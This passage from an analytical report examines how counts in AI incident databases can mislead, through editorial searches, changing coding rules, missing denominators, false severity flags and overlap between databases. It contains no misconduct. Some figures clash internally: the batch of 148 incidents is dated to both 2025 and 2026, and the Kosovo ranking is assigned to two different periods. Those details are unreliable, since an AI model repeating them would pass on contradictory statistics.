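Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found a similar gap for harm to workers. The OECD's monitor had 600 US incidents affecting workers from January 2023 to August 2024, while Ledford identified 57 labor-related incidents in the whole AI Incident Database. The two figures measure different things, because Ledford excluded speculative harms, while the OECD's software had marked 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats. Without these, the OECD's count would be about 390. Ledford chose the 57 by hand from about 126 incidents that matched keywords such as "hiring" and "compensation". A broader definition of labor could have doubled Ledford's count.

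### What a rising count shows

Booth (2026), in Time, presents growing numbers in the AI Incident Database as a sign that AI's potential for harm has become clearer. Reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and reports from the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total. A few coding mistakes couldn't explain increases this large, and confusion between categories doesn't affect the total. But the increases could come from more harm, more use of AI, more press coverage or more work by the editors.

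What editors search for can have a large effect on rankings. Atherton counted 108 new incidents from November 2025 through January 2026, compared with 148 from May through July 2025. Between November and January, Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and searched local coverage for earlier cases. Judging by the incident titles, this search produced 14 of the 25 incidents that Atherton grouped under political and civic influence. That group ranks second of ten, but would have tied for sixth without the Kosovo cases. The search made the archive more complete but the ranking less informative, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

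The AI Incident Database's rules also change. It accepts or rejects reports under "a growing rule set", and Atherton and McGregor expanded their editorial guide in its second version. Counts for recent years are incomplete because some incidents are added late. At least 37 of the 148 incidents added from May through July 2026 have dates in 2025, equal to about a tenth of the 362 in Stanford HAI's chart. This delay makes the latest year's count too low, which could produce a false decline at the end of a chart but can't explain the increase that Booth describes.

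A count can also rise while the rate falls. Aviation has a good denominator in passenger miles, and fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. No one has an equivalent denominator for all uses of AI, so the OECD divides incidents by the number of AI-related news events instead. Its *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that incidents are increasing but that this rate is stable, and the monitor's page now reports a fall in incidents as a share of AI news.

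That rate corrects for the growing amount of news about AI, but it doesn't measure how safe AI is to use. If newspapers published twice as many stories about AI investment, the rate would fall without anyone being safer. Narrower questions may have a better denominator. For example, an analyst can divide self-driving car crashes by miles driven if companies publish the mileage.

The OECD sorts its 14 themes by whether their share of media coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. If privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 incidents one year and 150 of 2,000 the next, its share falls from 10% to 7.5%, although the number of privacy incidents has risen by half. A "declining" theme may therefore still be growing, but more slowly than the others.

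### A test for published charts

To judge a chart, a reader needs to know the taxonomy version, the coder, the rules for including incidents and the number of incidents behind each bar. If the version, coder or rules changed during the period, the reader should ask how large an error the change could have caused. For a category with a true share of 10%, a rise in false inclusions from 5% to 7.2% could move the observed share from 12% to 14%. A new model or prompt could easily cause such a rise.

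In November 2024, the OECD's monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to language models for coding incidents. The OECD is recoding older entries the same way, but until it finishes, a chart that crosses that date may mix the two methods. The coding rules may have changed again since then. In December 2025, the model's options for the Autoland landing included "incident", "hazard" and "complementary information". Its explanations from December 2026 also mention "beneficial use", which would have suited the landing. If the OECD added that option in between, the monitor should now have fewer false positives, and a small fall in recorded incidents might reflect only that change.

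MIT's AI Incident Tracker (2025) handled a similar change well. In June 2025, it replaced its 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale and reclassified every incident. Charts made from the new data therefore use one scale throughout, but they are not comparable with charts saved before the update.

Comparisons can be unreliable even when all incidents are rated on the same scale. MIT offers an interactive chart of high-severity incidents by year, which users can filter by domain, cause and type of harm. The tracker rates 13 types of harm, and one option selects incidents in which any of them exceeds a chosen severity. Each incident therefore has 13 chances of a false "severe" rating. If each rating has a 1% chance of this error and the errors are independent, about 12% of incidents without severe harm will appear in the chart. Severe incidents are rare, so the false ones could outnumber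 the real ones. Each added filter also leaves fewer incidents, and a rise from 8 to 12 could be due to chance even if every code is correct.

The table applies the test to five comparisons.

| Comparison | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database | Yes, for recorded incidents | The difference is large and comes from one database, but it doesn't measure the growth of harm |
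| 398 norm violations and 47 hallucinations among child-related incidents | Yes, within that dataset | Coders would have had to move about 176 cases from one category to the other to hide a tie |
| Political influence in second place in the May–July 2026 batch | No | One search for cases in Kosovo produced most of the group |
| A small yearly change in severe incidents in one subdomain | No | The numbers are small and people agree poorly about severity |
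| The sum of the OECD, AIAAIC and AI Incident Database totals | No | The databases overlap and define incidents differently |

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both list the false alarm over a student's bag of chips at Kenwood High School, and Jiao and colleagues cite AIAAIC's record of it. Adding the three databases' totals would count this event three times. Matching records by date, place and people involved would remove many duplicates, but the total would still combine near misses, allegations and warnings under a mix of rules that no single database uses.
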